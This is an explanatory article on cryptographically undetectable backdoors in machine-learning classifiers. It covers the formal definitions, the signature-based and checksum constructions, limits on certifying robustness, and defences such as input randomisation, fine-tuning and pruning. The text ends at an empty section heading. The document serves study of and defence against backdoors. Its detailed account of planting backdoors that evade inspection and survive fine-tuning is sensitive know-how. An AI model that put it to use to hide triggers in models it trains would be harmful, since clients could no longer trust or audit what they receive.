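# Cryptographically Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models

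## Classifiers, backdoors and what "hard to tell apart" means

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden property that lets the holder of a secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice. Researchers have planted backdoors in neural networks experimentally since at least 2017. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any feasible inspection, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

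The models discussed here are classifiers, functions that take an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and return one label from a fixed list. Many classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on. The weights determine the function, so two networks with the same layout but different weights can compute entirely different things.

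A training algorithm sets the network's weights by repeatedly running labelled examples through the network and adjusting the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels. The weights start at random values because networks otherwise tend to get stuck in poor configurations, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. So the same code and data can produce a different network on every run. A client has no single correct model to compare with the one it receives, only a range of models that honest training might have produced, some more likely than others.

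### The bank's problem

Training takes expertise and a lot of computing, so organisations often pay someone else to do it. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that orders a loan classifier from an outside firm called Snoogle. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount, and returns "approve" or "refuse". The finished classifier passes the bank's test on records that Snoogle never saw. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor and kept the backdoor key, the secret that turns an ordinary application into a trigger (an input that activates the backdoor). With the key, Snoogle can find a few bits to change in anyone's application, such as the least significant bits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it. Snoogle sells this as a "profile-cleaning" service.

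The bank's check missed this because held-out records show only how the classifier behaves on typical applications, and triggers are not typical. If one application in a million were a trigger, a random test set of 10,000 records would have about a 1 per cent chance of containing one. Snoogle can make triggers far rarer. If a trigger must have 128 bits that exactly match values set by the key, a random application qualifies with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, roughly 3 in 10³⁹, and no test set anyone could assemble will include one. The bank would have to search for misbehaviour deliberately, and it is not obvious that a search can do better than sampling.

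Even classifiers that nobody has tampered with can go wrong on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to flip the output. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) give a geometric reason to expect these in *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes. Suppose each input consists of n bits, each an independent fair coin toss, and the classifier errs on 1 per cent of inputs. An inequality proved by Michel Talagrand implies that the share of inputs more than b bit-flips from any error is at most e^(−b²/n) divided by 0.01. For n = 10,000 and b = 300, that is about 1.2 per cent, so nearly 99 per cent of inputs can be turned into errors by flipping at most 300 bits, or 3 per cent of their length. The argument does not cover every input, and it requires independent bits, which photographs and loan records do not have.

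Anybody who finds an adversarial example can use it, whereas making a trigger requires a key. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that their backdoors need smaller changes to the input. For inputs with d coordinates, natural adversarial examples need a change of order √d, while the backdoors need only about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number. If d = 10,000 and ε = ¼, √d is 100 and d^ε is 10. Asking for a training method that guarantees a classifier free of adversarial examples doesn't help the bank either, because a malicious trainer can deliver a backdoored model that looks just like that method's output.

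### Planting and detecting before 2022

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, had already studied a client who accepts a model only if it scores well enough on held-out data. They planted backdoors by adding altered, mislabelled pictures to the training set. For a handwritten-digit classifier, the alteration was a single bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network mislabelled over 99 per cent of the digits that carried the pixel. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and their street-sign network labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

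Detectors soon followed. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found that altered pictures leave a trace inside the trained network. They recorded the numbers each training picture produced in one of the network's late layers. For each label, they found the direction along which those numbers varied most, deleted the pictures furthest out along it, and retrained the network from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, 250 altered pictures had been enough to make the network misclassify over 90 per cent of pictures containing the trigger. After retraining, the rate was within 1 percentage point of a clean network's.

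*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) described the trace as a property of "all known backdoor attacks", but *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) introduced an attack without it. The 2019 paper tested whether the spectral method could find 100 altered images among 800. The method was given the category to search and could flag 135 images, but in most of the experiments it caught none of the altered images.

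Goldwasser and colleagues call this sort of contest "cat-and-mouse games". Researchers called an attack stealthy if it evaded the published detectors, and judged a detector by whether it caught the published attacks, so a new paper could overturn either judgment. Nobody had stated what an inspector may look at, how long they may compute, or how much better than guessing they must do to count as detecting a backdoor. Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, told Quanta Magazine that the field reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built systems that worked but had no comprehensive theory of them.

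### Telling two sources apart

Cryptographers begin by limiting how much computation an algorithm may use. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on an input of length n, it takes fewer steps than some fixed power of n. At n = 100, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million, while one that tries all 2ⁿ possibilities takes about 10³⁰. Polynomial does not always mean practical. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of a method that needs n¹⁰ steps, which at n = 2,048 would take 41 million years on a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second. Cryptographers still use this convention because it does not depend on the machine, and because polynomial procedures chained together stay polynomial.

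The designer sets n, which might be the length of a key, and all these definitions describe what happens as n grows. A probability is negligible if it eventually falls below every inverse power of n, such as 1/n, 1/n² and 1/n³. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n³ is not. The threshold is set there because attackers can repeat their attempts. An attacker whose trick works with probability 1/n³ can try it n³ times, which is still polynomial, and expect to succeed once. If the probability is negligible, any polynomial number of attempts still leaves only a negligible chance of success.

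Now take two sources of objects, say honestly trained models and backdoored ones. A tester receives one object and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "honest". Its advantage is the gap between two probabilities:

|Pr[output 1 on a backdoored model] − Pr[output 1 on an honest model]|

A tester that outputs 1 on 52 per cent of backdoored models and on 50 per cent of honest ones has an advantage of 0.02. The two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time tester has a negligible advantage. This includes testers that nobody has invented yet, so the definition does not depend on which detection methods are currently known.

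Total variation distance is the largest advantage that any tester could have with unlimited computing power. It equals half the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the absolute differences between their probabilities under the two sources. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, it is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Someone who sees a single toss, and has no prior reason to favour either coin, can guess the coin correctly at most 55 per cent of the time. More tosses help, but k tosses can multiply the distance by at most k, so sources that start 2⁻¹⁰⁰ apart are still practically impossible to tell apart after a million samples.

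Two sources can be almost as far apart as possible in total variation and still be indistinguishable to any tester with realistic computing power. Consider a program that stretches a random 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. A tester with unlimited time could list them all and would almost never mistake 256 fair coin tosses for the program's output, so the total variation distance between the two is at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸. No real computer can try 2¹²⁸ seeds, and for a well-designed program nobody knows a much faster test. Most undetectable backdoors depend on this gap between what can be distinguished in principle and what can be distinguished with feasible computation.

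### One-way functions and signatures

The basic source of this kind of hardness is the one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert. Given the output on a random input, no polynomial-time algorithm finds an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate. Computing 53 × 61 = 3,233 is easy, and recovering the factors takes only a little trial and error, but the effort of factoring climbs steeply with size, and standard keys have 617 digits. Factoring one 260-digit number in September 2026 took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth some $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. A 270-digit number was factored the same month, according to Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026).

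Cryptographers can build a digital signature scheme from any one-way function. The signer generates a secret signing key, used to compute a signature on a message, and a public verification key, which anyone can use to check the signature. The primes above, 53 and 61, give a toy version. The verification key is the pair (3,233, 17), and the signing key is 2,753, which anyone who knows the two primes can easily calculate. To sign the number 2,790, the signer raises it to the power 2,753, divides by 3,233 and keeps the remainder, 65. To check the signature, anyone can raise 65 to the power 17, divide by 3,233 and confirm that the remainder is 2,790.

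A signature scheme is secure if an attacker who has obtained signatures on many messages they chose still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one, except with negligible probability. The toy scheme fails this test at any key size, because an attacker can pick a signature first and then calculate which number it signs. Practical schemes scramble the message before signing it. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes another attack on the version without scrambling, which starts with billions of queries to the signer and cuts the remaining work for a 2,048-bit key from 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰.

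For a backdoor the attraction is plain enough. Everybody can recognise a valid signature, and only the key holder can make one.

### What an assumption is worth

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Public-key cryptography relies on a handful of conjectured hard problems, as the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), and too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain that no better attack exists. Cryptographers therefore prove undetectability conditionally. They show that anyone who could test for the backdoor in polynomial time could use that test to solve, also in polynomial time, a problem for which nobody has found a polynomial-time solution. The claim that the backdoor is undetectable is then as credible as the claim that the problem is hard.

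Assuming that at least one one-way function exists is safer than assuming that one particular problem is hard. A fast method for factoring would not disprove the first assumption, because designers could build signatures from something else. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an attack on one particular scheme, a proposed signature scheme called HAWK that had come through two years of expert review. Anthropic's model Claude reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a small HAWK key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attack still takes exponential time, so it does not break HAWK under the definitions, but it does show that the proposed keys were too small.

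One of the 2022 constructions relies on lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that beats earlier methods on some of these problems, though only at key sizes far beyond any in use. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company said the work lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raises it in unstructured ones. The 2022 construction assumes only that the problems are hard on arbitrary lattices, so the news, if anything, favours it. Vaikuntanathan told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that only attempts to break cryptography would make people trust it more.

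With backdoors, though, a broken assumption hurts whoever planted the backdoor. A method for solving the underlying problem may also detect the backdoor, and a client who has kept the model can use that method years after delivery.

### What would make a trigger an intrusion?

Suppose the bank's classifier has a backdoor, and an application arrives whose amount ends in the digits that Snoogle's key specifies. The application uses the same form as every other, each field holds a permitted value, and the classifier processes it with the same weights and arithmetic. Nobody has broken into the bank's computers. Special treatment of inputs that share some property cannot reveal the backdoor either, because, as Gu and colleagues observed, people use neural networks partly to provide such treatment.

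Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, the line between a backdoor and a natural feature is largely artificial. They pasted hats, which are ordinary things to find in photographs, onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They left the labels unchanged and trained a classifier. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the output towards "cat". They also found that adding a tennis ball to other pictures draws the label "tennis ball" from a classifier trained on unaltered data. Every existing defence assumes something about the data or the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

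The bank may want to know whether its model has a backdoor, whether this particular application is a trigger, or only how to make any backdoor harmless, and answering one of these questions need not answer the others. For the second question, it is unclear what the bank should look for. An intrusion is influence that breaches a system's boundary, unlike ordinary intake, but the trigger crosses only boundaries that honest applications also cross. Perhaps the difference lies in how Snoogle made the model or what the bank wanted from it, or perhaps it is something in the weights and the application themselves that a test could find.

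## What an undetectable backdoor is

The 2022 definitions compare the honest training algorithm that the client asked for, called Train, with whatever algorithm the malicious trainer runs in its place. Both draw labelled examples from a data distribution D and return a classifier, here with the labels −1 and 1.

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of polynomial-time algorithms:

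- **Backdoor** is a training algorithm. It draws examples from D and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key, bk.
- **Activate** takes an input x and the key, and returns a trigger x′. The distance between x and x′ must be at most a fixed bound γ, and h̃(x′) must equal −h̃(x).

The distance can be the number of coordinates changed or the Euclidean length of the change. Activate has to work only on inputs in a specified set S. For one construction, the 2022 paper's claim that every input has a trigger nearby depends on the assumption that no valid input lies too close to the boundary between the labels. Without that assumption, S includes only the inputs that are far enough from the boundary.

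The following toy backdoor is adapted from a warm-up example in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a loan application is 1,000 bits long and the honest classifier ignores the last 128. Snoogle picks a random 128-bit string as its key and changes the classifier to reverse its answer whenever an application ends in the key. Activate overwrites the last 128 bits with the key. So γ is 128 changed bits, and S contains every application that does not already end in the key.

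### Indistinguishable from honest training

Undetectability is an additional requirement on a backdoor. A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the classifiers that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns. The tester trying to tell them apart receives one classifier and no key. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish three versions of undetectability, according to what the tester can see.

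Under statistic-access undetectability, the tester learns only averages over D. The definition fixes a set of scoring functions q that compare a prediction with the true label. For each q, the average score may differ by at most ε between honest and backdoored classifiers. If q is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the average is the error rate, the only thing the bank's held-out test measured.

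Under black-box undetectability, the tester can query the classifier on inputs of its choice. The toy backdoor meets this standard because it can change the answer only when a query ends in the key. The key is a random 128-bit string, and a tester who chooses queries deliberately is hardly more likely to hit it than one who samples applications.

Under white-box undetectability, the tester receives the complete model, including its weights. The toy example fails here because anyone who inspects the classifier can find the extra rule and the key. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, a tester with the whole model can make every check that a query-only tester can, so white-box undetectability is the stronger property.

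Even black-box undetectability requires backdoored models to be, on average, almost exactly as accurate as honest ones. A tester can draw a single labelled record and output 1 if the classifier gets it wrong. Its advantage is exactly the gap between the average error rates of backdoored and honest classifiers, so that gap must be negligible.

Undetectability is a property of a training procedure, not of a single model. For any backdoored classifier, there is a tester with a copy of it built in, which outputs 1 whenever it is given that classifier. The trainer must therefore draw the model at random from a distribution on which every efficient tester fails. Kalavasis and colleagues give an example of a design that doesn't work. The trainer hides a logical formula in the model, and some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula exactly when the model is backdoored. If the trainer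 always uses the same formula, a tester with a satisfying assignment built in will detect the backdoor every time, even though nobody knows a polynomial-time method that decides whether any given formula can be satisfied. The trainer needs a problem that is hard on randomly generated instances, because the hardest instances of a problem may be too rare to help.

### Why non-replicability is comparative

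In the toy example, anyone who sees one trigger can use the backdoor. A customer who has bought a cleaned profile can copy its last 128 bits onto another person's application and compete with Snoogle. A non-replicable backdoor prevents this.

The formal definition of non-replicability compares two polynomial-time attackers that both have the backdoored classifier. The first can also submit inputs of its choice to Activate and collect the triggers. Each attacker tries to produce two inputs that lie within γ of each other and receive different labels. The first attacker may not use a collected trigger as the altered input, since it could then succeed by pairing an old trigger with a new point nearby. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker that collects triggers, there is one that collects none and has at most a negligibly lower probability of success.

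Requiring that nobody without the key can find such a pair would usually be too strict, because most classifiers have natural adversarial examples. If an ordinary search finds one in 70 per cent of attempts, no property of the backdoor can lower that rate, but the trainer can ensure that seeing triggers does not raise it. The lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use a simpler, absolute version, in which finding any suitable x′ without the key must be hard. A classifier cannot satisfy that version if its natural adversarial examples are easy to find within the distance bound.

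The two versions coincide when Train returns only classifiers without adversarial examples and the backdoor is white-box undetectable. Anyone who could find an adversarial example from the backdoored model's weights could then distinguish the model from an honestly trained one by running the search and checking whether the pair it returns works. White-box undetectability rules this out, so an attacker who has no triggers almost never succeeds. Non-replicability extends this to an attacker who has seen triggers.

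A backdoor can have either property without the other. The 2022 construction based on digital signatures is non-replicable, but an inspector who sees the weights may find it. The construction that hides the backdoor in random numbers is white-box undetectable, but its Activate algorithm adds the key to the input, so anyone who has an input and its triggered version can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

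### Can anyone certify that a model is robust?

Goldwasser and colleagues describe four differences between their backdoors and natural adversarial examples. The backdoors use a key, require a smaller change to the input, and remain a threat to the client even when the trainer is asked to use robust training methods. The trainer can also plant a backdoor through the random numbers used in training, even if the client demands proof that the trainer ran the agreed code on the agreed data.

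Because a trainer can imitate even a robust training method, they argue that undetectable backdoors stand in the way of certifying robustness, that is, of establishing that a given classifier has no adversarial examples within some distance γ of valid inputs. The argument has three premises:

1. Train runs in polynomial time and returns only classifiers that are robust in this sense.
2. A trainer can plant a backdoor with bound γ that is undetectable with respect to Train.
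3. A certifier runs in polynomial time, has no more access to the model than the testers in premise 2, and passes, say, 99 per cent of Train's classifiers.

By premise 2, Activate can produce an adversarial example near every input in S for each backdoored classifier. But the certifier must also pass 99 per cent of the backdoored classifiers, up to a negligible difference, or it could be used to detect the backdoor. It therefore certifies models that have almost no robustness.

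The first premise is an idealisation, because Talagrand's inequality implies that some adversarial examples are hard to avoid. Robustness to smaller changes is still possible, and the 2022 backdoors use changes that small.

The second premise matters more. Goldwasser and colleagues apply the argument to every robust learning algorithm that anyone might develop. If one-way functions exist, this is right for certifiers that can only query the model, because the signature construction works with any Train. For certifiers that see the weights, the argument needs a white-box undetectable backdoor for the particular Train, and the 2022 paper gives these only for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that such backdoors exist for arbitrary training procedures. They can't exist when Train uses no random numbers and the client has the data, because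 the client can run Train again and compare the weights. This may take as much computation as the job the client wanted to outsource, but it runs in polynomial time, so the definition allows it as a test.

*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) describes a less trivial exception. Its training algorithm returns a two-class classifier in a restricted format, which makes the classifier less expressive. A verifier rejects anything not in this format and otherwise runs a robustness test that is reliable for classifiers of this kind. The deterministic version assumes that randomness does not enlarge the set of problems solvable in polynomial time. Because the verifier can distinguish the algorithm's robust output from a classifier with an adversarial example near every input, a backdoor of the second sort cannot be white-box undetectable here.

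As for the third premise, a certifier can avoid the conclusion by failing nearly all of Train's classifiers, including honest ones. It would never certify a bad model, but it would be useless to an honest firm that trains with Train. A certifier with unlimited time could also check every possible input, at least when there are finitely many.

So the argument rules out only an efficient check of the finished model that honest models usually pass, and only for a training algorithm that somebody can backdoor undetectably. It does not rule out a certificate about how the model was made. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), another set of MIT lecture notes, describes a scheme in which an honest party supplies the random numbers and the provider gives a cryptographic proof that it trained the model honestly. The client then relies on the model's provenance and does not have to search the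 weights for a backdoor.

### What the definitions leave open

A backdoor is undetectable only with respect to a particular Train, and an odd choice of Train can make undetectability trivial. Suppose a client orders a training algorithm that attaches a signature checker to the classifier, which reverses the answer when it sees a valid signature, and then throws away the signing key. A trainer who secretly keeps the key delivers a model with exactly the same distribution. No tester has any advantage in telling the two apart, even with unlimited computing power, but only because the client absurdly asked for a model that already contains a backdoor.

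Real constructions raise the same issue in a less extreme form. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that honest training ends by scrambling the model's program to protect trade secrets and private data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) objects that this makes even the honest models contrived. Sometimes there is no clear baseline. The white-box proofs of 2022 compare a backdoored network with one whose weights come from a known random distribution, but nobody can write down such a distribution for a pre-trained model's weights, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out.

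The definitions also do not require the key to be useful. Suppose a publicly known search finds adversarial examples within γ for some classifier. Backdoor can then be Train itself, the "key" can be a copy of the classifier, and Activate can be the search. This pair contains no secret, but it satisfies the definition of a backdoor on the inputs where the search succeeds. It is white-box undetectable because the trainer has changed nothing, and non-replicable because an attacker can run the search alone and gains nothing from seeing the results.

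Bogdanov and colleagues add the missing requirement that no polynomial-time attacker without the key can do as well as the key holder. They formulate it for a different kind of manipulation, in which distinct inputs produce almost the same output. The 2022 backdoor based on lattice problems does not meet their requirement, because someone without the key can efficiently outperform the key holder. This does not affect the proof that the backdoor is undetectable, but it weakens the claim that only the trainer and anyone it gives the key to can exploit the model for this kind of manipulation.

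The tester in these definitions never receives a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats a different problem, in which a defender receives a model and one input and must decide whether that input activates a backdoor. A proof that nobody can detect the backdoor from the model alone does not show whether this defender can succeed.

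### Three questions about one classifier

The toy classifier shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose that the bank can only query it.

*Is the model backdoored?* The bank cannot tell, because its queries will practically never include the key.

Suppose a customer submits an application that ends in the key, which makes it a trigger. The bank flips one of the last 128 bits and queries the classifier again. The answer reverses, which would not happen with an ordinary application, because the honest classifier ignores those bits. The bank has now discovered both the trigger and the backdoor with two queries. The black-box guarantee still holds because it applies to testers who must find a trigger on their own. But if Snoogle admitted to planting a backdoor and kept the key secret, the bank would still have to work out which applications were triggers.

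Snoogle can make this harder by having the rule also reverse the answer when the last 128 bits differ from the key in up to ten places. Only about one string in 2⁸⁰ qualifies, so random queries would still almost never find one, but the bank would now have to flip at least eleven bits of an exact copy of the key, rather than one, to change the answer. More generally, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that an attacker can design a backdoor that evades checks of any fixed neighbourhood size.

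In this example, the bank can make the backdoor harmless by replacing the last 128 bits of every application with random ones before classifying it. Honest answers stay the same, and a trigger survives with a probability of only about 2⁻⁸⁰, even under the looser rule. The bank never learns whether there was a backdoor or which customers tried to use it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of defence to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none.

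Replacing the bits works here because the bank happens to know which ones it can safely change. If the honest classifier used those bits, replacing them would make its decisions worse, and if Snoogle's rule checked for the key elsewhere in the application, the backdoor would still work.

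## Backdoors built from digital signatures

The toy example's backdoor rule looked for its key in one fixed field. Goldwasser and colleagues start instead with a rule that spreads the check over the whole input, then replace that check with a digital signature. Both versions work with any classifier. Snoogle trains the model honestly and adds the rule beside it, and a switch at the end selects which of the two supplies the answer.

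### A checksum over the whole application

Snoogle divides the input's coordinates into n blocks of roughly equal size and picks a secret string of n random bits, one per block. The backdoor rule converts each coordinate to a bit (0 if it is negative, 1 otherwise) and computes each block's parity, which is 1 if the block contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. If all n parities match the secret string, the rule returns the answer encoded in one designated coordinate. Otherwise, it returns the honest classifier's answer.

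Suppose an application has 12 bits in four blocks, 110 010 111 001, and the secret string is 1101. The last bit is the designated one, with 0 for "approve" and 1 for "refuse". The blocks' parities are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the first and third don't match the secret string and the classifier answers as usual. To get an approval, Snoogle sets the last bit to 0. This changes the fourth block's parity, so Snoogle flips another bit there to restore it, then flips one bit each in the first and third blocks. The result, 100 010 110 010, has the right parities and differs from the original in four bits. In the worst case, Snoogle changes the designated bit and one other bit in each of the n blocks, for a total of n + 1 bits.

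For any fixed input, a randomly chosen secret string matches the parities with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With four blocks (n = 4), that is 1 in 16, so the bank would soon find a trigger by chance. The 2022 paper suggests something like n = 2,048, for inputs with many more than 2,048 coordinates. As with the toy backdoor, choosing queries cleverly doesn't help, and the chance of a match in k queries is at most k × 2⁻ⁿ.

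Snoogle can flip any coordinate in a block, so it can pick the one whose change is least noticeable, such as a number close to zero. But anyone who reads the network can find the checksum's rule and its secret string. Triggers also reveal the string. Someone who knows the blocks can recover it by computing the parities of a single trigger. Without knowing the blocks, they need a large and varied enough collection of triggers. All triggers satisfy the same n parity equations, which standard algebra can recover from such a collection.

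### Signing the application

In the second version, Snoogle generates a signing key and a verification key. It builds the verification key into the classifier and keeps the signing key as the backdoor key. The classifier treats an input as three parts, (w, y, σ). The last n bits, σ, hold a possible signature, the single bit y holds a requested answer, and w is everything else. If h is the honest classifier, the backdoored classifier h̃ works as follows:

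- h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on the message (w, y)
- h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

Setting y = 0 selects the label 1 ("approve"), and y = 1 selects −1 ("refuse"). Activate sets y for the desired label, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. For an n-bit signature, this changes at most n + 1 bits and moves the input a Euclidean distance of at most √(n + 1). A 512-bit signature therefore requires changing up to 513 bits, a distance of just under 23.

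The classifiers h and h̃ can disagree only on inputs that carry a valid signature. Suppose an efficient method could take h̃, including its weights, and find an input on which h and h̃ disagree. A forger with only a verification key could then train a classifier, attach the verification routine for that key and run the method on the result. The method would return an input containing a valid signature on a message that nobody had signed. If the signature scheme is secure, this happens with negligible probability, so no such method exists.

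The backdoor is black-box undetectable because a tester who never queries an input on which the backdoored and honest classifiers differ sees exactly the answers the honest classifier would give. Like any black-box undetectable backdoor, it has practically no effect on accuracy.

### Why buying one trigger doesn't help

The signature covers w, the applicant's own data, so a customer cannot move a signature from one application to another. To prove non-replicability, Goldwasser and colleagues must also rule out cleverer uses of the triggers. They assume that the signature scheme is strongly unforgeable, meaning that an attacker who has seen a message's signature cannot produce even a second signature on that message. One-way functions are enough to build this stronger kind of scheme too.

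Suppose an attacker collects triggers and then produces a new pair of nearby inputs with different labels. The altered input almost never carries a valid signature, since that would be a forgery, so the attacker must have found an ordinary adversarial example. The proof shows that a second attacker without Snoogle's triggers could have found one just as often. The second attacker generates a fresh pair of keys, replaces Snoogle's verification key in the model with the fresh one, and runs the first attacker's method on the result. The second attacker has the fresh signing key and can therefore create every trigger the method needs. The method succeeds just as often as before, because a model with fresh keys has the same distribution as Snoogle's. The adversarial example exploits h, which is also inside Snoogle's model, so it works there too.

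The formal definition needs a small change for this argument to hold. It bars the attacker from submitting a collected trigger as the altered input in the pair, but the two inputs can be swapped. An attacker could submit the trigger as the ordinary input and the customer's original application as the altered one, and win every time. The proof works if the definition excludes collected triggers from both positions.

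### What the weights reveal

No efficient search finds an input on which h̃ and h differ, even given the weights. The backdoor can still fail to be white-box undetectable, because a tester who finds a signature-verification routine inside a loan classifier has reason for suspicion without such an input. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) calls the routine easy to discover.

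Once the bank finds the routine, it can run every incoming application through it, and any application the routine accepts is a trigger. The bank can also check old applications to see which customers used the profile-cleaning service, and it can remove the routine to recover the honest classifier. The bank still cannot make a trigger, because the weights contain only the verification key.

The bank may catch a trigger even without reading the weights. Changing any bit of a signed application invalidates the signature, so the flip test that exposed the toy backdoor's triggers also works here. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the backdoor survive small changes.

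They also show how to make the routine less conspicuous. If the signature includes a full record of its own verification, the network can check all the steps of that record at once instead of carrying them out in sequence. The routine then needs only a fixed number of layers, however complicated the signature scheme, although the signature gets longer. A version based on lattice problems fits into four layers and uses sine units for the arithmetic. Such a network might look more like a naturally trained one, but they could not prove that it hides the backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues instead obfuscate the whole network.

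### Inputs that are not bits

The proof assumes inputs made of zeros and ones. For real-valued inputs, the 2022 paper suggests using the sign of each coordinate as a bit. Threshold units can compute this bit exactly because their output jumps from 0 to 1. Many modern networks use ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output of a network made only of ReLU units is continuous, so it cannot compute the bit exactly.

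*Deep Neural Cryptography*, a set of slides by Shamir, Gerault and colleagues, shows how a ReLU unit can reveal a secret when it accepts inputs other than bits. A single unit can output 1 on one secret n-bit string and 0 on every other. Finding the string takes on the order of 2ⁿ queries if an attacker can submit only bits, but only n if the attacker can submit any real numbers and see the unit's output. Each query sets one coordinate far above 1 and the rest to ½, and the output is positive exactly when the secret string has a 1 in that position. Similarly, a signature check made of ReLUs might accept a string of fractions that corresponds to no genuine signature, which would let people without the signing key make triggers.

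The published paper of the same name, by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), gives a general repair that adds a few extra layers and comes with a security proof. For signatures, the repair makes the check reject any input with a coordinate too close to ½, so anyone who finds an acceptable string of fractions can also find a genuine signature. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round numbers. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) exploited the rounding and used 128 queries to extract the first-round key from a protected network that computes AES, a standard encryption method. They blocked their own attack, but it is still not known whether the whole construction is secure in rounded arithmetic.

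A signature check contains no secret to extract, so this attack doesn't produce forged triggers. But the black-box guarantee for an actual network depends on arithmetic details that the 2022 theorem leaves out.

### Fine-tuning as a cure

A client who cannot find a backdoor might try to damage it by fine-tuning, which means training the delivered model a little further on the client's own data. Fine-tuning usually uses gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a tiny change in that weight would alter the loss, a measure of the model's errors. If a tiny change in a weight would not alter the loss, gradient descent leaves that weight unchanged.

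The verification routine rejects every input that the client can produce, and it would still do so if its weights were slightly different. Fine-tuning therefore adjusts the honest classifier and leaves the routine unchanged. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, this is why most natural versions of the signature backdoor persist through fine-tuning.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* also proves that a trainer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes it. The new network computes the same function but is about three times as large and has one more layer. It contains three copies of the original and a final unit that takes their majority vote. Changing one weight inside a copy can affect only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The final unit compares the sum of the votes with 3/2. Since the copies always agree, the sum is 0 or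 3, so small changes to the threshold have no effect. Small changes to the vote weights have no effect either. Gradient descent depends on the effect of changing each weight separately, and because that effect is always zero, it leaves the network unchanged.

This theorem is less alarming than it sounds. The proof uses networks of threshold units with outputs of 0 or 1. Gradient descent rarely changes the weights of such networks even without the extra copies, which is why engineers avoid hard thresholds in training. The proof also covers only losses that depend on the network's answers, while many training recipes add a penalty on the size of the weights, which changes them directly. A client who fine-tunes a model and finds that no weights have changed also has good reason to be suspicious. The plain signature backdoor serves Snoogle better because the classifier around it trains normally.

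Still, the bank cannot rely on fine-tuning, which corrects only behaviour that the bank's own data triggers. Pruning may work better against this backdoor. Eggen and colleagues describe a defence called fine-pruning, which removes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean data, and the unit that signals a valid signature is never active on such data.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* reports that fine-tuning weakened a different planted backdoor in some configurations but not consistently. The 2022 paper left open how far its white-box backdoors can be made to persist, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* did not test this.

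### A working version, for attack and defence

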